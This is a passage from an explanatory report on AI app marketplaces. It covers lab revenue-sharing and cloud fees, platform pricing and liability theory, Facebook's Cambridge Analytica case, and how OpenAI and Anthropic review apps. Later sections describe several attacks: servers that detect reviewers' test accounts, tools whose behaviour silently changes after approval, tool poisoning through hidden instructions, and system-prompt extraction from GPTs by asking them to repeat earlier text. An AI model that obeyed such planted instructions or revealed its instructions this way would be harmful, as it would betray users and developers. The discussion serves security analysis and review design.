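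Model use in the study app comes out of the user's own plan, so someone who uses most of the allowance there may have too little left for ChatGPT. When the allowance runs out, the developer has to pay for further calls or stop the service until the allowance renews. The developer also has to decide what to do about people without a suitable plan. Inquisitr puts ChatGPT's paying users at nearly 100 million, or about one in twelve of its weekly users. An app that relied entirely on paid allowances would exclude most ChatGPT users, so many developers will still need to budget for model calls.

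The allowance's cost to OpenAI depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the study app already ran on OpenAI's API, OpenAI loses $6 of monthly revenue for each customer who switches to the allowance. One extra $20 subscription would make up for about three such customers. If the app previously ran on a competitor's model, OpenAI loses no revenue and pays only to run the extra calls.

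That cost may be low. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At the same ratio, $6 of model calls would cost OpenAI about 90 cents to run. OpenAI's costs could be quite different, and the estimate excludes the research that produced the model. Still, it suggests how a lab might afford to give away usage that looks expensive at its list prices. Anthropic, by contrast, forbids people to use their Claude subscriptions in outside tools.

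### What the cloud companies keep

So far the lab has received the whole $6 that the study app spends on model calls. It receives less if the developer buys them through a cloud company. Many businesses already rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and can add Claude to the same account. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* explains that the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

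Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on a confidential draft of Anthropic's share offering documents, reports that sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025. That was 47% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. According to Hindustan Times, it put the share at 48% for the first half of 2026, but that figure also includes Microsoft. The share therefore grew very quickly until 2025 and then roughly levelled off, while the amount of money kept rising.

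Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in fees in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales they made. At that average rate, if the study app's maker had bought its $6 of model calls through one of them, the cloud company would have kept 96 cents and Anthropic would have received $5.04.

The rate seems to have risen a lot since then. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, and 48% of that is about $7.8 billion. Hindustan Times reports that fees to channel partners, the companies that sell Claude on Anthropic's behalf, were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. If that whole increase went to the three cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of the $7.8 billion, more than Apple's standard rate.

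Channel partners also include other companies, so the figure for the cloud companies is probably lower. But if the cloud companies had still been taking 16 cents, they would have received only about $1.25 billion, and Anthropic would have had to pay more than $1.4 billion to the other partners. That seems like a lot for partners that get much less attention in accounts of the filing.

The fees may have grown so much faster than sales because some contracts give the cloud company a share of Anthropic's profit on each sale instead of a share of the price, though this is a guess about the contracts. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of running its models in the first half of 2025, and 85 cents a year later. A 40% share of that would have risen from about 5 cents to 34 cents per dollar of sales.

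OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft looks very different in OpenAI's accounts. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says that when a customer buys $1 of tokens through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI counts its cut of about 20 cents as revenue. The two companies have renegotiated their partnership more than once, so that figure may not match their current contract. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider of the service, which would normally pay for running the model out of its 80 cents, so the split doesn't mean that Microsoft makes four times as much profit as OpenAI.

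The difference also makes the two labs' revenues hard to compare. Anthropic treats itself as the main provider, so it counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a cost. Futurum Group says that US accounting rules permit both methods. OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese report by 龙 that relays Reuters. Subtracting $2.7 billion of fees from Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 would reduce it by about 17%, but the company would still be growing extremely fast.

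The cloud companies also temporarily hold much of Anthropic's money. 龙 reports that customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, with 60% of it due to come through Amazon and Google. A dispute with either company could delay payments from customers who had no part in it.

Besides fees, these relationships involve investments and computing contracts. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and holds at least 6.6% of it, while Amazon has invested about $18 billion and holds roughly 9%, according to Hindustan Times. They have limited formal power as shareholders, since Anthropic's filing describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". They have more power as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion from Microsoft. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on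 $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing in November raised the commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion.

The cloud companies also sell AI models of their own. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and contract terms and might favour their own models over Claude. Selling through a cloud company also affects how much the lab can see of how customers use its model.

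Anthropic accepts all this because the cloud companies have sales teams and customers that it would take years to match. But a direct sale is worth more to it. If a customer spends $1 million on Claude through a cloud company that keeps 16%, Anthropic receives $840,000. If the cloud company keeps 35%, Anthropic receives $650,000. If the same customer commits the $1 million directly to Anthropic and spends $100,000 of it in the Claude Marketplace, Anthropic still has $900,000, even with no commission and before its partners buy any model calls. That may be part of why it can afford to run the marketplace for free. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). As a listed company, it will have to publish quarterly accounts, which may show whether more customers are buying from it directly.

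## What each payment rule rewards

A lab can make money from a marketplace without charging developers. *Platforms and network effects* (Belleflamme and Peitz, 2016) describes how platforms attract one group of users so that they can earn money from another. A lab can do this by giving developers free access to its users and then charging the users for an assistant with many apps.

### Why developers may pay nothing at first

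The economist Mark Armstrong worked out how far a platform should take this. Armstrong (2005), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, which a journal published in 2006, covers both platforms that compete and a platform with no competitors. For the platform with no competitors, the most profitable price for developers is:

**price = cost of serving a developer − benefit one more developer brings to users + markup**

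The benefit is what an extra developer is worth to one user, multiplied by the number of users. The platform subtracts it from the price for developers because it can charge users that much more without losing any of them. The markup is larger when few developers would leave over a price rise. A matching formula gives the price for users.

Suppose a lab spends $2,000 a year on reviewing and supporting each developer. One more app is worth a hundredth of a cent a year to each of 100 million paying users, or $10,000 in total, and the markup is $3,000. The price is then $2,000 − $10,000 + $3,000 = −$5,000, so the lab should pay the developer $5,000 a year to join. But cash payments would attract people who build junk apps to collect them, so a lab may prefer to charge nothing and offer help or publicity.

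The formula suggests that these generous terms may not last. Armstrong's basic model treats all developers as equally valuable, but the four-thousandth app probably adds less than the tenth. If it adds only $1,000, the same calculation gives a price of $4,000. White and Weyl write that platforms in such industries commonly charge little while few people take part, then raise prices once the service has matured. OpenAI's decision not to charge transaction fees on ChatGPT Wallet "initially" would fit that pattern.

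Developers may also have to pay more because they can list an app in every assistant, while many users stick to one. Armstrong calls this "competing bottlenecks". Each lab controls access to its own users, so it can charge developers to reach them and use the money to compete for more users.

Apple only partly fits the theory. It took 30% of paid app sales from the day its App Store opened in 2008, when the iPhone was still new. But it charged no commission on free apps, so it too subsidised many of the developers who made the phone more useful.

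A low price doesn't guarantee that anyone will join a platform. In one of Belleflamme and Peitz's examples, none, half, or all of the potential users can join at the same price, depending on what each expects the others to do. OpenAI's 2023 plugins failed even though the company took no commission on them.

The formula also leaves out some benefits and harms. Weyl (2009) points out in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* that a profit-seeking platform counts only the benefits to users who are close to joining or leaving. If a subscriber depends on an obscure translation app but would keep subscribing without it, the app's value to that person doesn't affect the lab's profit. Harm to strangers, such as people who receive spam from an app, doesn't affect profit either, unless it eventually loses the lab money or customers.

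### What developers and labs do under each rule

**Payment by usage** rewards developers for getting people to use their apps more. A recipe app that asks six questions before suggesting dinner could earn more than one that answers at once. OpenAI may have corrected for this in its GPT payments, but it never published a formula. It has a good reason to catch fake accounts and padded conversations because it pays for them. It has less reason to worry about an app that real people use too much, since habitual users are less likely to cancel their subscriptions.

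**A commission** rewards developers for making sales and for moving those sales somewhere the commission doesn't apply. It also makes them more careful about costs. Suppose the $15 study app spends $1 a month per customer on a second model call that checks its quizzes for errors. Without a commission, dropping the check raises the developer's monthly margin per customer from $9 to $10, or 11%. With a 30% commission, the margin rises from $4.50 to $5.50, or 22%. The saving is $1 either way, but a company with thin margins may need it more.

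A commission makes popular apps more valuable to the lab, including those with problems. Teh's *Platform governance* identifies another effect, which arises when each sale costs the seller almost nothing. A percentage of revenue is then nearly a percentage of profit, so the platform benefits when sellers can keep their prices high. In Teh's model, strict quality control makes good products easier to find, which increases competition and can lower prices. The platform may therefore set its standards too low. Teh's example is Steam, a computer game shop that takes 30% and has reportedly been reluctant to adopt cheap measures that would raise the average quality of its games.

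Teh finds that when each sale costs the seller a lot, the platform's interest shifts towards more competition and more sales. The study app spends $6 of its $15 on model calls, so it is much less like a computer game. But if a lab covered those calls through users' allowances and then charged a commission, the app's cost per sale would fall close to zero, making the arrangement more like Steam's. Teh's model is about competition between sellers rather than harm to users, and its result can reverse if strict standards remove so many sellers that the rest can raise their prices. Still, it suggests that adding an allowance could change how a lab polices its directory.

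**Redirected spending** rewards developers for satisfying the people who approve software purchases, who may want security certificates, access records and a supplier they can reach by phone. Developers can also benefit from money that is about to expire. A bank with $150,000 of unused commitment in December might spend it on software it would not have bought from a fresh budget.

The lab mainly wants the bank to renew, because next year's commitment might be worth $1 million, while a 15% commission on that $150,000 would bring in $22,500. This gives the lab a strong reason to keep bad software away from the bank, but less reason to worry about the bank's own customers.

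**A portable allowance** rewards developers for using the lab's model freely, because someone else pays. The study app could generate three versions of each quiz and discard two, and the student might notice only when the allowance ran out. But the developer could run the $1 error check without paying for it. The lab wants apps that attract subscribers, preferably ones who use little of their allowance. It also has a reason to stop developers from wasting calls or reselling access, since it pays for the computing.

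### A listing decision in numbers

A simple model shows how these incentives could affect the decision to list an app. It's only an illustration, with invented numbers. The lab lists the app if

**rS + g − k − λH > 0**

Here S is the app's annual sales and r is the commission rate. g is the lab's gain from extra use of its platform, and k is the cost of review. H is the expected harm to everyone, and λ is the share of that harm the lab bears through damages, fines, refunds or lost business.

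Suppose an app has $100,000 in annual sales, brings the lab $5,000 through extra use, costs $2,000 to review, and causes $60,000 of expected harm. The lab bears a tenth of that harm.

| Arrangement | Commission | Gain from extra use | Review cost | Harm the lab bears | Lab's net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commission | $0 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | −$3,000 | Refuse |
| 15% commission | $15,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | List |
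| 30% commission | $30,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $27,000 | List |
| 15% commission, lab bears 40% of the harm | $15,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $24,000 | −$6,000 | Refuse |
| No commission, but the app buys $40,000 of extra model calls from the lab | $0 | $39,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $31,000 | List |

Any commission above 3% changes the lab's decision. At a 15% commission, the lab must bear more than 30% of the harm before it refuses the app.

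Whether society should want the app depends on its total benefit to users, the developer and the lab. Suppose that benefit is $40,000, after the developer's costs but before subtracting review and harm. It can be less than the $100,000 in sales because most of that money is a transfer from users to the developer and the lab. Listing the app then leaves society $22,000 worse off, yet a lab that charges 15% of sales makes $12,000. The lab also has no financial reason to pay for a better review, because if it found the problem, it would have to give up a profitable app.

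The table's last row shows why a lab may not judge apps neutrally even if its marketplace charges no commission. It assumes that the app spends 40% of its sales on the lab's model, as the study app does, and that serving those calls costs the lab 15 cents per dollar it charges, the previous section's estimate for Anthropic. The lab then gains $34,000 from model calls, more than it would get from a 30% commission. This assumes the developer wouldn't have bought those calls without the listing. If the app was already running on the lab's model, the listing may add very little.

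A commission can also help safe apps. A harmless app might have $20,000 of sales, bring the lab $1,000 through extra use, and cost $2,000 to review. Without a commission, the lab loses $1,000 if it reviews the app properly and lists it, so it might refuse the app or skimp on the review. With a 15% commission, the lab gains $2,000. Cheaper automated review would also help, without making the harmful app more profitable.

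### How much of the harm the lab should bear

Making the lab bear all the harm would lead it to refuse some good apps, because it receives only part of their benefit. Suppose the app in the table had a total benefit of $100,000. Listing it would leave society $38,000 better off, but a lab that charged 15% and bore the full $60,000 of harm would lose $42,000, so it would turn the app away.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a fuller version of this problem, in which the platform can't tell safe firms from harmful ones without checking. It can deter harmful firms by charging a higher price, or it can pay for audits that catch some of them. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction than safe ones. If victims can't make them pay much, a price high enough to deter them would therefore drive away the safe firms first, so the platform has to rely on audits.

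Suppose a safe firm gains $40 from an interaction with a user and has a 10% chance of causing $100 of harm. A harmful firm gains $50 and has a 60% chance of causing the same harm. Neither firm can pay damages. The platform charges $40 per interaction, the most that safe firms will pay. Each interaction with a harmful firm costs society $10, because it causes $60 of expected harm and brings $50 of benefit.

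| Platform pays per harmful incident | Platform's result from an interaction with a harmful firm | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Gains $40 | Doesn't audit |
| $50 | Gains $10 | Doesn't audit |
| $83.33 | Loses $10 | Audits as much as is best for society |
| $100 | Loses $20 | Audits too much |

Without liability, the platform loses a customer when it catches a harmful firm. Liability of $50 makes harmful firms less profitable, but the platform still doesn't audit. At $83.33, the platform loses the same $10 as society, so it audits as carefully as is best for society. At $100, it overspends on audits because it ignores the $10 that a harmful firm keeps after paying the platform.

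Regulators couldn't calculate such an exact figure for real apps. But judging by the model, a small fine may have no effect if the platform still profits from the apps it's supposed to catch. Spier and Van Loo (2025) use similar reasoning to argue that economics doesn't justify broad legal protection for platforms, partly because automated monitoring has become practical.

Hua and Spier also explain when liability is unnecessary. One case is when harmful firms can pay in full for the damage they do, since they then have no reason to join. Another is when users must agree to each transaction, can see how carefully the platform checks firms, and take all the harm into account. Poor checking then lowers what users will pay, so the platform loses money without any lawsuit. This incentive is weaker if users can't see the checking or if much of the harm falls on other people. Chat assistants often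 meet the consent condition, because users install an app and approve many of its actions. They do worse on the other two, because a user can't see how thoroughly OpenAI tested the hotel app, and a wrongly sent email may harm someone who has never used ChatGPT.

The models also assume that apps are good or bad from the start, or at least have a known expected harm. That assumption doesn't fit well when a developer changes an app's code after review.

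### Facebook's developer platform

Facebook's platform, which opened to outside developers in 2007, is a real test of the theory. By the early 2010s, an app could ask for access to information about a user's friends as well as the user. Depending on the permissions and the friends' settings, this could include the friends' likes, birthdays, hometowns and work histories. The friends didn't have to install the app or know that it existed.

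Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used this access for a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed his app, and Facebook later estimated that he might have obtained data on as many as 87 million people, more than 300 for each person who installed it. He broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned about the transfer from a newspaper report in December 2015 and asked those involved to confirm that they had deleted the data. The wider scandal began in March 2018, when newspapers published the account of a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

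In July 2019 the US government sued Facebook on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint alleged that Facebook generally gave developers access to user data without screening them or their apps, requiring only that they accept its terms. It also alleged that Facebook enforced its rules inconsistently, often based on whether it benefited financially from the developer. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle the case, without admitting the allegations.

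Facebook took 30% of purchases in games for part of this period, but it charged nothing for access to friends' data. In the listing model, the commission was therefore zero for most apps. Facebook still let them in because it benefited when apps gave people more reasons to use the site and see advertisements. If the complaint is right, Facebook also spent almost nothing on review because it barely did any. Much of the privacy harm fell on friends who hadn't chosen the app. In *Platform Liability Rules*, Hua and Spier (2023) describe the underlying conflict, which is that when more people take part, a platform earns more from advertising or data, but the harm grows too.

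The allegation about enforcement fits the model even better. If Facebook went easier on developers who made it money, it behaved like the lab that refuses an app at 0% and lists it at 15%. But this doesn't explain how Kogan got in, because his quiz wasn't an important source of revenue. Weak screening seems a more likely explanation, so a lab shouldn't concentrate only on its biggest partners.

Facebook began to address the risk in April 2014, four years before the scandal, when it announced that it would end most access to friends' data. Existing apps got another year, however, and according to the complaint, Facebook let some developers keep access for much longer. OpenAI's review and data rules today are stricter than the practices the complaint describes. But people tell assistants about their health, money and families, so even a small extract from a conversation could reveal more than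 a list of Facebook likes.

### What opening up can gain

Facebook could have prevented much of this harm by admitting far fewer developers, but then users would have lost useful apps. Kevin Boudreau's *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010) gives a sense of how large such losses can be. Boudreau studied 21 systems for handheld computers, such as electronic organisers, from 1990 to 2004. Some owners let independent companies build devices for their systems, and some also gave up part of their control over the system itself.

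Giving outside companies more access sped up the development of new devices by up to five times, depending on how much access they got and how the owner provided it. Giving up control as well sped it up further, but the effect was about a tenth as large.

If AI platforms work like the handheld platforms Boudreau studied, a lab can get most of the benefit of opening up by letting developers in while keeping the power to review and remove apps. But Boudreau counted new devices, which doesn't show whether they were good or whether they harmed anyone. A handheld maker also had to design and manufacture a device, while one person can publish an AI app in an afternoon. Opening an app directory may therefore increase the number of products more, and their average quality less, than opening a handheld platform would.

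A lab may also undervalue these gains. A free app that helps thousands of people fill in government forms earns the lab no commission and perhaps brings very little extra use. If the lab earns $500 from the app and reviewing it costs $2,000, the lab loses money by listing it, however much good the app does. The listing model can therefore lead labs to list too many harmful apps with high sales and too few useful ones with no sales.

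### Reputation and large customers

The listing model may make labs look more careless than they are, because it leaves out the cost of a scandal, which can far exceed what one app brings in. If the app in the first table had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a scandal that lost the lab $20 million in business sales, the expected loss would be $20,000. That would turn the lab's $12,000 gain into an $8,000 loss, and the lab would refuse the app without any change in the law.

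This argument is strongest for business customers. A bank can ask for audit reports and records of what an app received, and it can take its next contract elsewhere. These customers come closer to the case in which Hua and Spier find liability unnecessary, at least for harm to the customer. Hua and Spier also find that fierce competition between platforms can lead to more checking than society needs.

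Consumers have less information. Hua and Spier note that people may hesitate to leave bad reviews for fear of retaliation, while some sellers manipulate reviews or buy fake ones. Reviewers also can't warn people about harm that nobody has noticed, such as the recipe GPT sharing health details with an advertiser.

Facebook's experience suggests that a platform may not lose many customers even after a famous scandal. Its revenue rose from about $56 billion in 2018 to about $71 billion in 2019, despite the Cambridge Analytica story. The penalty was large, and revenue might have grown faster without the scandal, but advertisers kept buying. Many had few other ways to reach as many people. A business that buys model calls can switch to another lab much more easily, so reputation should restrain labs more than it restrained Facebook. It will restrain them least in free consumer apps, where users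 know little about the checking.

### OpenAI's new focus on revenue

OpenAI has recently given its staff a stronger reason to think about what each product earns. By April 2026, the company was cutting side projects to concentrate on products that made money. That month, Semafor's *View* argued that OpenAI needed users more than sales, because a chatbot that connected people's digital lives could compete with Apple and Google. Altman also wrote that month that OpenAI wanted to be "a platform for every company, scientist, entrepreneur, and person", according to DT Next's *High-wire act*.

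On 3 December, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that the company's main goal should be "time-discounted revenue", which values money expected later less than money received now. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" and told staff to plan around six months instead of two years. In one of his examples, reported by Mint, the same spending would attract more users in one region but more expected revenue in another, and staff should generally choose the revenue.

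The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that OpenAI's sales had stalled. According to Mint's account, they were running at $50 billion a year at the end of September and stayed roughly flat through November, about 20% below the company's internal goal, which implies a goal of around $62 billion. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing fast. Constantin reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

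The memo also says OpenAI will "thread safety and security through everything we do", and tells staff to resist business pressures that get in the way of the company's mission. Brockman says OpenAI will still make some long-term bets. The press accounts mention no plan to charge app developers and don't suggest that OpenAI has loosened its reviews.

Still, discounting future money could affect safety if staff discount costs too. A harmful app may bring in revenue this month and lead to a penalty years later. Facebook paid its penalty about five years after Kogan collected most of his data. In the listing model, suppose the lab's $6,000 share of the harm arrives in five years and the lab discounts future money by 20% a year. That cost now counts as only about $2,400. Without a commission, the lab's $3,000 loss becomes a gain of about $600, and it lists the app. OpenAI hasn't published a discount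 rate, and every company discounts future money to some extent, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

The focus on revenue could also encourage caution. Brockman told staff that OpenAI would sometimes build new capabilities for paying customers before it could offer them to everyone. Large businesses are among the customers best able to inspect a product and reject it. Starting with a smaller group would also give OpenAI a chance to find problems before a wider release.

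For now, ordinary app commissions would do little to close OpenAI's revenue gap. If the 4,000 apps it counted in September each had $100,000 in annual sales, a 15% commission would bring in $60 million, or about 0.1% of $50 billion. Reviewers would face much more pressure to be lenient with a few very large sellers, because they would know that a single app with $1 billion in sales would bring in $150 million.

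## Reviewing apps before and after they are listed

Even strict reviewers can only reject an app for problems they can find. A reviewer at OpenAI can read the Harbour Hotels app's descriptions and try its tools, but the program behind them runs on Harbour's computers, where Harbour can change it the next day. The labs have handled this problem in different ways.

### OpenAI's submission process

Harbour first verifies its business name. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* warns that OpenAI rejects any app published under an unverified name. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* sets out the rest of the process as it stood in late November 2026:

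1. Harbour uploads a package containing the app's name, description, icons and privacy policy address. The package can also include skills, which are written instructions for the model, sometimes with small programs attached. OpenAI's software checks the package for errors.
2. Harbour connects its MCP server. It proves that it controls the web address by posting a code from OpenAI there.
3. OpenAI's software reads the server's list of tools and flags problems. Harbour has to fix setup errors, but it can leave other findings for the review team to judge.
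4. Harbour supplies a test account with sample data, five requests that the app should handle, three that it should not carry out, and a video of the app working.
5. Harbour confirms that it follows OpenAI's policies and submits the app.
6. OpenAI emails its decision. If it approves the app, Harbour chooses when to publish. If it rejects the app, Harbour can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal by replying to the email.

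The Lisbon search could be one of Harbour's five ordinary requests. One of its three other requests might ask for another guest's booking, which the app should refuse to show.

OpenAI says it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so it doesn't promise that a person will try every app. But it would have little reason to demand test accounts and videos if people never used them.

The common reasons for rejection are mostly practical. The reviewer can't log in, a test request gives the wrong result, or the app returns personal data that its privacy policy doesn't mention. The reason that matters most for safety is a mislabeled tool, such as one that sends emails but is labeled read-only, because the wrong label could lead ChatGPT to skip a confirmation.

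OpenAI also requires developers to list every operation separately. Without this rule, Harbour could submit one general tool that accepts any command, show the reviewer a room search, and later use the same tool to cancel bookings. Anthropic has a similar rule and rejects tools that both read and change data.

Some developers have found the process slow and vague. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reports that OpenAI rejected the same app four times, with a wait of one to two weeks each time. OpenAI objected to a label without saying which tool it was on. The current portal shows automated findings for each tool before submission, which should help with the vague feedback. OpenAI still gives no estimate of how long a review takes.

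### Anthropic's two levels of review

Anthropic calls an MCP server in its directory a connector. Developers submit a connector through a ten-step form that covers the server's address, its tools, the company behind it, how users log in, and what happens to their data. Anthropic also asks developers to confirm that they have run every tool themselves and to accept seven policy statements on subjects such as prompt injection and financial transactions.

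Anthropic's software then scans the submission and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. If a connector looks especially useful, Anthropic may automatically select it for a slower "Verified" review, in which people test each tool. Developers can't apply for this review. A person also reviews some other submissions. OpenAI asks for test materials for every app that has a server.

The Verified and Community labels are fairly new. In an April 2026 FAQ, Anthropic promised "one review process for everyone". By June, Anthropic's *Connector verification* told users that the company had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security" but had not reviewed Community ones in depth. In November, Anthropic called the Verified label "a quality signal" and described the review behind it as a functional test. A functional test can show that a tool finds the right file, but it may not reveal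 where else the server sends that file. Users who see a checkmark may assume that Anthropic has checked both.

Choosing connectors by usefulness directs reviewers' time to the products people use most. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *A First Look at GPT Apps* that the top 1% of GPTs accounted for 90% of daily interactions. If use of a directory of 4,000 apps were equally concentrated, carefully testing the 40 most used would cover 90% of its use.

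But an attacker may need only a few victims. A connector for a little-known payroll program might have a hundred users but access to the salaries and bank details of thousands of employees. It would make sense to choose connectors for human review based on what they can access as well as how useful they are.

Anthropic treats plugins differently. A plugin is a bundle of files that a developer keeps on GitHub, which can include skills, programs and links to connectors, so Anthropic can inspect all of it. According to Anthropic, its software scans each new version it picks up from the developer's repository, holds some for a person to read, and rejects others. By default, a reviewer publishes each version that passes. If an update to a listed plugin fails the security scan, later versions wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. Developers can appeal each decision once.

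While a new version waits for review, users keep getting the last published one. That protects them from a bad update but can also delay a good one. If Anthropic holds a security fix for review, users stay exposed to the flaw until the fix is published.

### What a developer can change after approval

| Change | When it takes effect in ChatGPT | When it takes effect in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Code on the developer's server | Immediately | Immediately |
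| A new tool | After automated checks | When the developer adds it to the server |
| A tool's description or safety labels | After automated checks, with the old version in use until then | When the developer changes it on the server |
| The description in the directory | After a new review | After a reviewer approves the edit |
| Files bundled in a plugin | After a new review | After a new scan and, by default, publication by a reviewer |

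OpenAI scans each published server daily. Suppose Harbour adds a tool for ordering breakfast, rewrites the description of its search tool, and deletes its cancellation tool. The next scan removes the cancellation tool straight away. The breakfast tool appears once it passes the automated checks, and the search tool keeps its old description until the new one passes.

This works well for changes that appear in a tool's description, but OpenAI keeps a copy of the description and not of the server's code. Harbour could make the search tool also reserve a room without changing the description or the read-only label. The scan would find nothing new, and ChatGPT might run the tool without asking the user.

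Harbour can also change the interactive panel in the conversation without a new review, as long as the panel keeps the same address and stays compatible with what OpenAI approved. OpenAI limits which websites the panel can contact, but a panel that showed hotel photos during the review could later ask guests for their passwords and send them to Harbour's own server. That would break OpenAI's rules, but the daily scan of tool descriptions might not catch it.

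A dishonest developer might not need to wait for approval before making its app misbehave. Harbour creates the reviewer's test account, so it could program its server to detect that account and hide the misbehaviour whenever someone uses it. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. OpenAI could make this harder by booking rooms through ordinary accounts that Harbour can't recognise. That would be difficult with an app for a hospital or a company's accounts department, because OpenAI can't easily become a customer.

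Anthropic leaves more to the developer. In July 2026, its *Manage your listing after publishing* told developers that there was "no scheduled re-review" of MCP servers and that Claude would pick up new tools the next time it connected. By December, Anthropic had dropped those words, but developers could still change a connector's tools without resubmitting it. Anthropic's directory policy mentions ongoing reviews, so Anthropic may check some servers later, but it doesn't say how often.

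As a result, a developer can add a tool that deletes files just by updating its server, but has to wait for a reviewer to change its icon in the directory. This gap is more serious because Claude can run a tool labeled read-only without asking the user each time. Anthropic advises users to watch for "unexpected changes in tool behavior", but they may see little sign of a problem if a connector returns the right answer while secretly copying their data.

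### What researchers found in OpenAI's earlier stores

The best-documented AI directories are the ones OpenAI has replaced. In *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied all 1,038 plugins in OpenAI's first store, which they monitored from November 2023 until it closed to users in April 2024. They built their own plugin, recorded the traffic between it and ChatGPT, and used the results to design security tests for the other plugins.

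The researchers found faulty access controls in 173 plugins, or 17%, which can let people reach data or functions they have no right to use. Another problem, in 368 plugins, could expose developers' credentials, such as the keys their programs use to log in to other services. Links to legal documents, which OpenAI required, didn't work for 271 plugins. The researchers reported the problems to OpenAI, which made some improvements. The problems are mostly signs of careless work, and an automated check could easily have found the dead links.

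Accounts conflict on how OpenAI reviewed GPTs for the GPT Store. When OpenAI opened the store in January 2024, it described a new review system that used both people and software. Zhang and colleagues, who followed three GPT directories for ten months, write that GPTs needed no review before release. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI published GPTs first and checked them afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to extract the private instructions of the 10,000 most popular GPTs, of which 7,706 were still public in February 2024. They mostly asked each GPT to repeat the text above the conversation, which worked for 87% on the first attempt. Repeated and translated requests raised this to 90%. They got the contents of uploaded files from only 13% of the GPTs that had any. They also found more than 705 GPTs with nearly identical names and descriptions, so a user looking for a particular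 product could easily have opened a copy. OpenAI's current rules ban copycat designs and impersonation.

OpenAI required GPTs that used outside services to link to a privacy policy. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 most popular GPTs and found 91 that used such services, across 109 web domains. The privacy policy links worked for 92 domains (84%). Nine of the remaining links were invalid, including one that was still a template placeholder, and five led to a company's home page. Even a working link doesn't guarantee full disclosure, since few of the policies that Wu and colleagues checked clearly disclosed everything an Action collected.

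Popularity was a poor substitute for review. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took the 1,000 most used GPTs in each of eight categories in March 2024, kept those with more than ten ratings, and compared each GPT's usage with its rating. The correlation, which can run from −1 to 1, was between −0.15 and 0.07 in every category, so usage barely predicted ratings. Some GPTs' descriptions also exaggerated what they could do.

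Su and colleagues list virtual girlfriends and academic cheating among the products that conflicted with OpenAI's policies. In *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), David Rodriguez and colleagues tested how common such violations were among 782 custom GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work. One language model wrote requests designed to draw out forbidden behaviour, and another judged the answers. The judge's decisions closely matched labels made by people.

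About 59% of the GPTs showed at least some sign of breaking the rules. The researchers picked categories where they expected trouble, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole store. Popular GPTs were no more likely to follow the rules than obscure ones. The researchers traced most of the violations to OpenAI's underlying model rather than to anything the GPTs' makers had added. Stricter app review would have prevented few of these violations, because ChatGPT itself would have given much the same answers.

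### What turns up in open registries

An open registry lets almost anyone publish, with few or no checks. Many registries of MCP servers work this way, and researchers can often download and read the code.

In 2025, Mohammed Mehedi Hasan and colleagues ran security scanners on 1,899 open-source MCP servers. They found ordinary software vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. In 5.5% they found signs of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions that manipulate the model. The same year, Xiaofan Li and Xing Gao gathered 67,057 servers from six public registries. They concluded that attackers could hijack a substantial number of these servers because the registries didn't vet submissions.

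Skills can be risky even when they contain no program, because the model or the user may follow the written instructions. In January 2026, Yi Liu and colleagues published a study of 31,132 skills from two marketplaces. Their scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26% and patterns suggesting malicious intent in 5.2%. The following month, a partly overlapping team published a study of 98,380 skills from two community registries. They checked the behavior of the suspicious ones and confirmed that 157, about 0.16% of the total, were malicious.

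The second percentage is less than one-thirtieth of the first. The two figures come from different samples and use different standards of proof. A skill that reads a folder and sends it to another computer might be stealing files or making a backup, and a scanner can't always distinguish the two. A directory that rejected everything its scanner flagged would therefore turn away many honest developers.

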